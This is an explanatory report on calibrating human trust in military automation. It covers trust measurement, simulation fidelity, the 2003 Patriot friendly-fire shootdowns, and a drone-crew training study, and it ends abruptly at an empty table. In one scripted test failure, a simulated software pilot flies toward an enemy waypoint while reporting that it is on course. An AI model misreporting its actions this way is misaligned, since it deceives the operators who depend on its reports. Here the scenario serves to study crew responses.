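# Building trust in military AI through simulation, and when simulated results mislead

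## What calibrated trust means, and the kinds of military simulation

Military personnel work with machines that sort radar tracks, fly aircraft, pick out targets in video and recommend plans. Soldiers and pilots often first use such a machine in a cockpit simulator, a computer game or an exercise without live ammunition, and there they form a view of what it is good for. Judging whether that view is right, and whether it still holds in real weather against a real enemy, draws on two fields. One is the psychology of how people come to depend on automation, which began in earnest with studies of industrial controllers in the 1980s. The other is military modelling and simulation, which has its own vocabulary and disputes about when a simulation is good enough.

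### Trust and reliance

The usual starting point is a definition from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review by two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. Trust is not needed when the person already knows what the machine will do, or when being wrong about it would have no consequences. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, likewise hold that trust needs risk. They also report an objection to using the word for machines, because trust between people usually involves a judgement about motives, and present-day software has none. They keep the word but use it to mean an expectation about how the machine will behave.

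Reliance is the act of leaving a task to the machine or accepting its advice. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors also affect whether a person relies on a machine. An operator may trust an autopilot but lack the time to switch it on, or distrust it but leave it running because both hands are busy. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people put moral questions to an AI agent that appeared either as a humanlike robot or as a web page. The participants rated the agent as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it.

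Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do. Lee and See chart this with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, points above it are overtrust, and points below it are distrust, which more recent writing calls undertrust. Overtrust leads people to use a machine where they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads people to leave a capable machine unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) applies the same distinction to armed forces, where too little trust in a capable system wastes time and reduces efficiency, and too much trust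 in a limited or untested one leads to over-reliance.

### Four outcomes, and a worked example

A machine's answer or proposed action is right or wrong, and the person accepts it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person relies** | correct reliance | over-reliance |
| **Person rejects** | under-reliance | correct rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that fits the table. Under that definition, a person relies on advice appropriately when they tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

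Counting how often people agree with a machine doesn't measure how often they rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the two may have reached the same answer separately. One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore defines over-reliance as dropping a right answer for wrong advice, and the opposite error as keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a civilian study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports the two errors separately. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. When two AI helpers agreed on the same wrong answer, the second figure rose above 10%.

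In an invented example, a machine succeeds at 95 of 100 tasks in a simulator and at 80 of 100 in the field. A user who has trained long enough in the simulator expects five failures in every 100 tasks, so her trust is well calibrated there. In the field the machine fails 20 times in 100, so she now overtrusts it, although her attitude has not changed. She may not notice soon. If failures are independent, the machine has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of getting its first ten field tasks right, so roughly one user in nine would see a perfect record and feel that their trust was justified.

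A trust questionnaire could give the same high score in both places, so a high score is not in itself a success. Suppose a machine succeeds 80 times in 100, and a training course raises a user's expectation from 60 successes to 95. The course has replaced undertrust of 20 points with overtrust of 15. Experience does not reliably correct such errors either. De Visser and some of the same colleagues had earlier studied teams of people and uncrewed vehicles, and found that trust rose with experience even though the robot made many mistakes.

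A user's trust needs to match the machine's reliability in each condition, not only its average. Suppose the 100 field tasks consist of 60 in clear conditions, where the machine gets 57 right, and 40 in dust and clutter, where it gets 23 right. The total is still 80. Suppose the user, working by hand, succeeds three times in four whatever the conditions. A user who knows only the average will leave every task to the machine, since 80 beats 75, but one who knows where the machine is weak will take over in dust and clutter.

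| Per 100 field tasks | Leaves every task to the machine | Takes over in clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Relies, machine right | 80 | 57 |
| Relies, machine wrong | 20 | 3 |
| Rejects, machine right | 0 | 23 |
| Rejects, machine wrong | 0 | 17 |
| Tasks done successfully | 80 | 87 |

The second user completes seven more tasks (57 by machine, and 30 of the remaining 40 by hand), but she scores lower on a simple count of the two "correct" outcomes, 74 against 80. Rejecting a machine that would have been right does little harm if the person can do the job anyway, and a great deal if she can't. The four outcomes therefore need weights before anyone can add them up, and in combat the weights can be very unequal. Firing on a friendly aircraft, for example, can be a much worse mistake than checking a hostile one twice.

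In Lee and See's terms, the second user's trust has good resolution, meaning that a large change in the machine's ability produces a correspondingly large change in her trust. It also has specificity, meaning that her trust in one function, such as navigation, is separate from her trust in another, such as target recognition, and changes with conditions.

People find it difficult to calibrate their trust. In a drone-control task that de Visser and colleagues report, each participant supervised four drones with software that recognised targets in images. Some participants had four flawless drones, while others had three flawless drones and one that was right only 70% of the time. When the experimenters disclosed which drone was faulty, participants trusted it much less, as they should have, and made more accurate decisions than participants who were not told. But they also gave the three flawless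 drones lower trust ratings, and checked their work more often, than did participants who knew that all four were flawless.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

A person can learn different things about a machine from different kinds of military simulation. The US Department of Defense's glossary of modelling and simulation (DoD, 1998) sets out the standard scheme, which sorts simulations by whether the people and the equipment are real.

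In a live simulation, real people operate real systems. For example, tank crews on a training range drive real tanks but shoot at each other with lasers instead of shells, so the hits are simulated. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, such as a cockpit simulator, to practise hand skills, decision-making or communication within a team. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the systems are simulated. Officers feed in orders, but the program determines what happens. A computer model for a staff exercise may treat a whole battalion as one unit with averaged characteristics and run through days of fighting in minutes. AcqNotes' *simulator types*, a reference page on American defence procurement, lists uses for such models, including putting large organisations under stress and generating statistics.

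The glossary describes its own scheme as problematic because human participation and equipment realism both vary by degrees, which leaves no clear boundaries between the categories. The scheme also has no category for simulated people operating real equipment, such as smart vehicles. This omission was minor in 1998, but it means the scheme has no place for a real jet flown by software.

Forces also mix these kinds of simulation, a practice DoD calls hybrid simulation. For example, a pilot flies a real fighter while a computer on the ground sends simulated enemy aircraft to the radar display. Another pilot, in a simulator hundreds of miles away, may fly as wingman in the same battle. The pilot in the air feels real acceleration, burns real fuel and could hit the ground. But the enemy's tactics are only as good as its program, and its missiles are simulated.

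Militaries use simulation mostly for practical reasons. An hour in a simulator generally costs far less than an hour in a fighter, and nobody dies if two simulated aircraft collide. Simulation also helps keep tests secret, because foreign satellites and ships can watch a flight test and record its radar and jamming signals, whereas a simulator sits inside a building. And testers can rerun the same battle many times from the same starting point, changing only the machine's settings.

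Rare failures are perhaps the best reason to use simulators to build trust. If a fault appears once in 1,000 flights, a crew would have to fly about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of meeting it. In a simulator, an instructor can produce it on the first morning. But a crew that meets the fault in every fifth training session may greatly overestimate how often it happens, even though they learn what it looks like. A crew that never meets it will underestimate how often it happens.

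### Fidelity

DoD defines fidelity as the accuracy of a representation when compared to the real world. That definition is too coarse for questions about trust, since a simulation can be accurate in one respect and very inaccurate in another. It helps to separate three kinds of fidelity.

Physical fidelity concerns how the equipment looks, feels and moves, including whether the switches are in the right places and whether the seat shakes. Behavioural fidelity concerns what the simulated things do, including whether the software partner makes the same mistakes as the real one, equally often and under the same conditions, and whether the enemy reacts. Psychological fidelity concerns the person's state, including workload, fatigue, fear and the knowledge that a mistake will have consequences.

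Behavioural fidelity probably matters most for learning how far to trust a machine, and physical fidelity can distract from its absence. If pilots train in a perfect replica of a cockpit but their simulated robotic wingman never loses its radio link, they learn that the link is reliable, and the realism of everything else makes that lesson more convincing. Face validation, a common check, offers only limited protection. People who know the real system judge whether a simulation's inputs and outputs seem reasonable, without reviewing its code, and a wingman that never fails might well seem reasonable to them. Accreditation, the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for use, applies to a specific purpose, so approval for teaching landings doesn't establish whether pilots will learn where a machine's judgement fails.

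Engineering can't fully solve the problem of psychological fidelity, because trust by definition involves vulnerability, and simulators exist largely to remove it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review by researchers at George Mason University and the US Air Force Academy, calls trust "effectively meaningless" where no bad consequence is possible. Experimenters restore some risk artificially, for instance by threatening a simulated convoy with attack if it follows a bad route, but this threatens only the score or the story, and participants are in no physical danger.

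This could bias the results in either direction. The review cites evidence that people rely more on themselves when risk is high, which suggests that they rely on the machine more in a simulator than they would in combat. It also cites evidence that busy people rely on the machine because they have no attention to spare. Combat may be far busier than the exercise, so the simulator may instead understate reliance. There is no general reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

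### Three ways of measuring trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They infer it from people's self-reports, behavior, or physiological responses.

Questionnaires are the most common method of measuring trust. The best known, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has twelve items on qualities such as the system's reliability, integrity and apparent deceptiveness. Questionnaires are easy to give and address trust directly, but they interrupt the task. Researchers therefore tend to give them rarely or at the end, when participants already remember the task as more orderly than it was. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, self-reports don't consistently match behaviour, the Checklist is biased towards positive answers, and the most frequently used instrument is a scale researchers make themselves, often a single question, which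 makes studies hard to compare. General attitudes towards automation are also a poor guide to behaviour. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people whose questionnaire answers marked them as prone to complacency caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for the others.

Calibration is also hard to measure because trust scores and success rates are in different units, so a score of six out of seven can't be compared with a success rate of 80%. A few instruments come closer to allowing that comparison. On one scale for human-robot interaction, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will do particular things, and a researcher can check those estimates against the robot's record.

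Behavioural measures record how often people accept the machine's advice, check its work, take back control or hand over a task they could do themselves. They suit simulators, which can log every keystroke without disturbing anyone, but they don't record people's reasons. A crew that lets the software run may trust it, or may be overloaded or have had too little training to know how to intervene. Averaging removes more information. Four acceptances and one refusal give a "trust rate" of 0.8, which doesn't show whether the refusal came at the right moment.

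Physiological measures include eye movements, heart rate, sweat on the skin and electrical activity in the brain. They can track a person second by second without asking questions. Eye tracking has the best record. Someone who keeps glancing at the autopilot's display probably trusts it less. But a pilot may also stop glancing because something outside the window has become more urgent, and a racing heart can mean distrust, hard work or excitement. The equipment also needs trained staff, and the results mean little unless the researchers decide beforehand what change they expect and when. The 2021 review recommends pairing behavioural measures with questionnaires in any case, and using physiological measures to support them.

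Most of this experience comes from laboratories. Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, searched ten years of literature for trust measures that might suit military flying. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated how suitable each measure was. The team recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 with caution and rejected 6. They write that further research is needed on how well even the recommended measures perform in operations.

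### Two transfers

Two different things have to carry over from a simulation to the world, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The first is the machine's performance. Konaev and colleagues give the civilian example of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulations. On the road, it responded poorly to people who behaved unexpectedly, by crossing where they shouldn't or walking beside a bicycle. Engineers can measure such a gap without asking anyone about trust, by running the same software on matched tasks in both settings.

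The second is the person's trust. This can fail to carry over even when the machine performs identically, as when a pilot who let the software fly in the simulator takes back control when his own life is at risk. It can also carry over when it shouldn't, as with the user who kept expecting 95 successes and got 80. To measure this transfer, researchers have to observe people in both settings, ideally the same people, and record what they expect of the machine and what they do with it. They also need the machine's performance record, because behaviour alone doesn't show why trust changed. A pilot who accepts software in the simulator but overrides it in the air may have noticed that it flies worse there, or he may just be frightened.

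## Patriot missile crews in 2003: trained by drill to trust the system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down two aircraft from their own side. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses a radar and a computer to track objects in the sky and launches missiles to destroy them. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait. Another hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, who were flying the Tornado, and Nathan White, the Navy pilot.

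The evidence comes from official inquiries and from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, rather than from an experiment. At the Army's request, he and a team spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls warning the Army against depending on Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He therefore had a position to defend, but he had taken it eleven years before the shootdowns.

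### From a radar track to a launch

When the radar picks up an object, Patriot's computer compares the object's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria for each kind of threat, then displays a symbol for the best match on the crew's screen. The crew is supposed to determine whose object it is, whether it is hostile, and whether the rules allow them to fire, none of which the radar can supply. An operator must authorise any launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile already in flight.

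A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there is more traffic and more ambiguity, and Hawley's early studies found its algorithms too "brittle", or unreliable in unusual situations, for use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews turned it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after that war. If he is right, some of the overtrust of 2003 came from real combat, and training then reinforced it.

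### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, describes what happened. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base. As it began its descent, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

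In principle the crew had four ways to find out that the symbol was wrong.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF signal (Mode 4) | The crew sent it. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and gave no reply. |
| Unencrypted IFF code (Mode 1), which all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes. |
| The wider air picture held at battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. |
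| Watching the track for longer | The crew fired before the aircraft's path changed. |

The Mode 1 codes might not have helped, since a power supply failure could have stopped the Tornado's equipment from answering in any mode. The inquiry still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. It also found that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited. Waiting was the only check they had left, but they believed a missile was about to hit them.

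### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

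There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor, a newer type that uses its own sensor to search for its target as it closes in, found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. His earlier article, Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), describes the aircraft as misclassified, as does the Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's outside advisory panel on science and technology. The difference matters for training. A crew can learn to spot a mislabeled aircraft, but if the later account is right, there was no real object behind the label, and the fatal misunderstanding was about what "ready" would do. The standby arrangement was also less than two weeks old.

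An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered that hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what their training and commanders had taught them. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so in practice the military went from relying on Patriot too much to almost not relying on it at all. The change harmed no one because no more missiles came.

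### What the crews had practised

The British inquiry called the crew fully trained, but found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It also found that training had concentrated on generic threats, with too little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board agreed that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and added that this suited a war of heavy missile attacks. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

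The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain that drill suits jobs with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up the equipment, but not an air battle, where the right next step depends on what has just happened. A trainee can pass a test on every separate task without understanding the battle as a whole.

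Crews learned that part of the job mainly through simulation. Patriot has training software built into its equipment, and the Army's schools also have separate training devices. Hawley and colleagues adopt the phrase "the scenario is the curriculum", meaning that crews learn to handle only the situations the scenario writer includes. They report that a scenario loses its value after about three uses, because trainees recognise it and start playing to beat it. They also saw a lot of what they call free play in units, in which crews fought simulated battles without an expert to explain why a decision was good or bad. A crew that shot at everything and heard no objection could finish such a session believing it had done well.

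Training was short, too. A US officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine, with more than half of the assistant's initial course spent on maintenance. Israeli officers needed at least 31 months for the equivalent post, including time served in units, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40. Hawley and his co-authors do not claim that either of the longer figures is correct. Longer training alone would not fix the problem, since two more years of the same drills could have made the crews trust the system even more.

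### How a scenario set can teach the wrong base rate

A base rate is how common something is before one looks at the evidence for a particular case. Here it is the mix of real missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board reports nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days of the war, among some 41,000 coalition flights. Neither its summary nor the British one counts the missiles and aircraft in the training scenarios, so the size of the crews' error in judging the real mix is unknown. An invented example shows how large that error could be.

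Suppose that a system raises a missile alarm for 99% of real missiles and, by mistake, for one friendly flight in 10,000. These rates are illustrative and are not Patriot's. Suppose also that a training session contains 20 missiles and 20 friendly aircraft. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms).

| Illustrative figures | One training session | The war |
|---|---|---|
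| Real missiles | 20 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 20 | 41,000 |
| Real alarms expected | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| False alarms expected | 0.002 | 4.1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99.99% | 68% |

The machine is the same in both columns. In training, a crew would expect one false alarm in 500 sessions, so they would reasonably conclude that an alarm means a missile. In the war, nearly one alarm in three would be false. If the system mislabelled one flight in 1,000 instead, only 18% of alarms in the war would be real, while the figure in training would still be 99.9%.

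The trust crews learned in those sessions would be about right for a war with many more enemy missiles than they faced in 2003. With 200 enemy missiles and the same friendly traffic, 98% of alarms would be real. That fits the Board's remark that the protocol suited heavy missile attacks.

Someone who believes that 99.99% of alarms are real has almost no reason to check them, but a few more seconds of checking are much more valuable if 32% are false. That false alarm rate doesn't by itself mean a crew should hold fire, because a ballistic missile might carry a chemical warhead, which worried commanders in 2003.

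In combat, US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so about 82% were against real threats. But the only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, one of the two friendly aircraft. One case is too few to estimate a rate, and crews may have correctly ignored other false alarms that nobody counted. Still, a good record against ballistic missiles was no evidence that the anti-radiation missile symbol was reliable, and crews needed a separate expectation of how often each symbol would be right.

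### The other causes

Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the RAF inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, one of which covered both crew training and firing doctrine. The other seven were the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the fault in the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

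The inquiry did not rank the causes of the shootdown, but some of its findings are firmer than others. It stated that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented it, but said that a longer wait would "probably" have done so. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower given what Iraq was known to have. Better training would have helped only at the very end of this chain of events, and it's hard to see how it could have taught crews to wait when doctrine required them to engage early.

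Identification also failed in a case where no Patriot crew made the decision to fire. On 25 March an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had illuminated his aircraft, believing it to be an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board reports that Mode 4 had performed badly in many earlier training exercises and that it was "puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The exercises had exposed a real fault, but the people who could have acted on it did not. The Board also pointed out that with 60 batteries watching 41,000 flights, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere.

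Other analysts look beyond the crews to earlier causes. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases, emphasizes how militaries buy and write their software. Hawley's account is similar. His team blamed both the crews' misuse of automation and designers who had automated every function they could without asking what would be left for people to do. It traced the crews' shortcomings to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), is more cautious and says that training and interoperability problems "may have been a contributing factor".

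These findings make it plausible that poor training contributed to both shootdowns. It probably mattered more in the Tornado case, because the crew saw a wrong label and had some time to question it.

### What Hawley recommended, and what changed

In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended that the Army restore effective human control over engagements and reconsider how much expertise the job demands. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote its advice that crews should train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". In effect, this means staging machine failures, which researchers have since tried with drone crews.

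They warned that if trainers followed that advice by simply adding the two 2003 incidents to the scenario set, crews would learn to recognise those two incidents, and the training would become another drill. They wanted testers to push the system until it failed, work out why, and tell crews in which situations it was unreliable, so that crews could adjust their trust accordingly. They also doubted whether even well-prepared operators could do this in combat, and called for experiments.

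The Army changed the equipment more readily than the teaching. Armed Forces Journal describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement, replacing the improvised standby arrangement. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School also ran a demonstration course for an operational unit, with expert instructors and repeated practice under close supervision. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures. Units could later buy more of the kind of training equipment used in the demonstration, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. The same article quotes the Pentagon's head of operational testing, who found that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

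By 2017 Hawley could report some progress. The Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. But courses were not substantially longer, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when crews met something they had not trained for. He and his co-authors had feared this outcome in 2006. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, by Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, describes a computer-based aid for practising firing decisions that the Army Research Institute has worked on with the contractor Northrop Grumman. The public record is thin after that, and it is unclear whether Patriot crews in 2026 train for longer, or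 see a more realistic share of friendly aircraft, than they did in 2017.

### Rules written by people, and rules learned from data

In 2003, Patriot's computer classified objects by applying rules that engineers had written. Most current systems for recognising targets learn from examples instead.

The base-rate problem carries over unchanged, because it comes from the mix of traffic in the sky and would affect any classifier that makes mistakes. The difficulty of staying alert beside a machine that is nearly always right also carries over. Major General Michael Vane, the Fort Bliss commander who asked for Hawley's study, described it as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

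Weak points are usually harder to find in a learned classifier than they were in Patriot. Before the war, someone with access to Patriot's classification criteria could have compared them with the speeds and heights planned for returning coalition aircraft, and noticed that a descending Tornado would match. A learned classifier usually has no such list to read, so testers have to find its mistakes by running it on a great many cases, and repeat the work whenever engineers retrain it. Until they do, scenario writers don't know which typical errors to include.

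## Teaching a drone crew what its software partner gets wrong

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise handling surprises, and Hawley's team asked for experiments on whether operators could learn to adjust their trust. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. The researchers warned some crews operating a simulated drone that their software pilot made mistakes, and let them see it malfunction in training. They then recorded how these crews coped when it failed during missions.

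### The crew and its task

The simulator reproduces the ground station of a remotely piloted aircraft. A crew of three has to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the aircraft and the photographer works the camera. Each sees different information on screen, and they communicate by typed messages.

The crew members need one another to get a good photograph. The navigator first tells the pilot where the target is and what speed and height limits apply there. The pilot and photographer then agree on a height and airspeed that suit the camera's zoom and shutter speed. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good enough, and the crew either moves on or tries again. The score for each target starts at 1,000 and drops by one point for every second the aircraft spends near it, and a missed photograph loses 200 points, so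 a late message lowers the score.

The 60 participants were 18 to 33 years old and came from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. They formed 30 crews, each with a navigator and a photographer. The pilot was a member of the research team who followed a script in another room, but the researchers told the crews that it was a "synthetic teammate", a computer program with limited language.

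### A person playing the software

Researchers call this hidden-operator method Wizard of Oz, after the man behind the curtain. The script specified when the pilot sent messages, what they contained and how the pilot chose the flight path. Another team used the same method to introduce Marines to a robot through a game.

The method lets researchers study how people work with a machine before anyone has built it. In this case, engineers had already built a software pilot for the simulator, but a person in its place was easier to reconfigure and could fail at planned times. Real software might not fail at all during a seven-hour session, or might fail differently for each crew, which would make the crews hard to compare.

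The drawback is that the scripted failures only reflect someone's idea of how software fails. In two of the three failures by the pilot that the researchers analysed, the remedy was to keep sending accurate information until the pilot understood. This worked because the script was written that way. A real program may misread the same message the same way every time, and a crew that had learned to persist would then lose time it could have spent on another solution.

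The crews also had no real machine to work with afterwards, so the experiment couldn't measure a sim-to-real gap or show whether trust learned in the simulator carried over to a real aircraft.

### Three kinds of training

Johnson and colleagues designed the training after comparing the three most effective teams with the three least effective in an earlier experiment in the same simulator. When equipment failed, crews seemed to need to share information quickly between workstations. When the software pilot failed, they seemed to need persistence, which the researchers thought required noticing the problem without giving up on the software. Six teams provide little evidence for designing a training course, but the training experiment was a way to test these ideas.

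Every crew went through half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission with a researcher guiding them. Ten crews had control training, which covered the basics of the job.

Ten crews had calibration training. Their slides described the software pilot as "still in development" and prone to mistakes and malfunctions, and said crews would need to be persistent with it. During the practice mission the pilot was slow to answer, and the researcher prompted participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. From this mild demonstration, crews learned that the pilot would sometimes fail, but very little about when or how. Hawley's team had wanted trainers to be much more specific and tell Patriot crews in which situations the system was unreliable.

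The remaining ten had coordination training. Their slides encouraged them to share essential information, and in the practice mission the pilot sent or requested it after 20 seconds instead of 60. The researchers expected the participants to adopt this pace and keep it after the pilot returned to its usual script, a process they call entrainment.

All the crews then flew five 40-minute missions, each with 11 to 13 targets. The first mission had no failures, and each of the other four had two staged ones.

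| Mission | Failure of the equipment | Failure of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The photographer's flight data disappear. | The pilot fails to understand messages and keeps asking for the same information. |
| 3 | The pilot's flight data disappear. | The pilot applies the wrong speed and height for the target. |
| 4 | The photographer can no longer send messages to the pilot. | None on its own (see below). |
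| 5 | All the crew's screens shut down one after another. | In a simulated hijacking, the pilot heads for an enemy waypoint while reporting that it is on course. |

Mission 4 also had a combined failure, in which the pilot lost its height and speed data and moved on before the photographer had a good picture. The researchers left this failure out of their analysis. Crews had five and a half to ten minutes to overcome each failure, which meant fixing or working around the problem and getting a good photograph.

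### What the training changed

The table gives the main results. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the training had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

| Measure | All three groups | Coordination against control | Calibration against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot failures overcome | χ²(2) = 6.66, p = .036 | More, p = .024 | No improvement |
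| Equipment failures overcome | χ²(2) = 0.32, p = .853 | No improvement | No improvement |
| Score for photographing targets | F(2, 934) = 3.20, p = .041 | Higher, p = .007 | Not significant, p = .173 |
| Messages offering information, per request | F(2, 30) = 4.73, p = .016 | Higher, p = .030 | Not significant, p = .517 |
| "I trusted the pilot", after mission 5 | F(2, 25) = 6.35, p = .006 | Not significant, p = .164 | Higher, p = .002 |
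| Longer trust questionnaire | F(2, 25) = 1.66, p = .210 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help crews with equipment failures and calibration training to help them with the pilot's failures. But only coordination training helped with the pilot's failures, and neither course helped with equipment failures. The researchers suggest that an equipment failure forced crews to send information by an unusual route, such as through the navigator when the photographer's link to the pilot was down, whereas crews had practised only the usual route in coordination training. Sending prompt messages through the usual channels was closer to what the pilot's failures required.

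That explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result, and the result is not strong. The researchers ran separate tests for the two types of failure, and a strict correction for two tests would lower the significance threshold to .025, below the overall p-value of .036. Each group also faced only 30 failures of the pilot (ten crews, three failures each), so a few recoveries could account for much of the difference.

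The target scores need similar caution. Judging by the 934 in the table, the analysis seems to have treated each photograph as separate evidence, although there were only 30 crews. If a crew that is slow at one target tends to be slow at the next, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. The finding about messages looks sounder, because it uses one figure per crew for each mission and two observers agreed closely on how to classify the messages.

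The experiment found no effect of calibration training on performance, but that result isn't conclusive either. The researchers had calculated that 27 crews would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small to detect some effects, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The trust results depend on which questions the researchers asked. Participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale after missions 1 and 5. After mission 5, crews with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement than control crews did. They also agreed more strongly than crews with coordination training, though that difference was barely significant (p = .049). The change between the two ratings also differed by type of training (F(2, 25) = 6.67, p = .005), and agreement held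 steady in the calibration group.

The same participants answered eight other questions about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity. Those answers showed no significant effect of training, and no significant difference in how trust changed (p = .214). Johnson and colleagues conclude that calibration training may have affected people's general sense of trust without much altering their view of these qualities. If crews had learned how capable the pilot was, their answers about ability should have changed. But the researchers report no separate test for ability, and the answers about benevolence could have masked a change there.

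### Maintained trust and calibrated trust

Johnson and colleagues describe the steady answers as a sign that the training calibrated trust, but steady answers indicate only that trust was maintained. Trust is calibrated when it matches performance, and as *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out, assessing this directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The experiment didn't compare trust with such evidence.

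Four invented crews show why the difference matters. Suppose that a software pilot fails on 7 tasks in every 100.

| Invented crew | Failures expected per 100 tasks, before any occur | Expected afterwards | What happens to trust | Match at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
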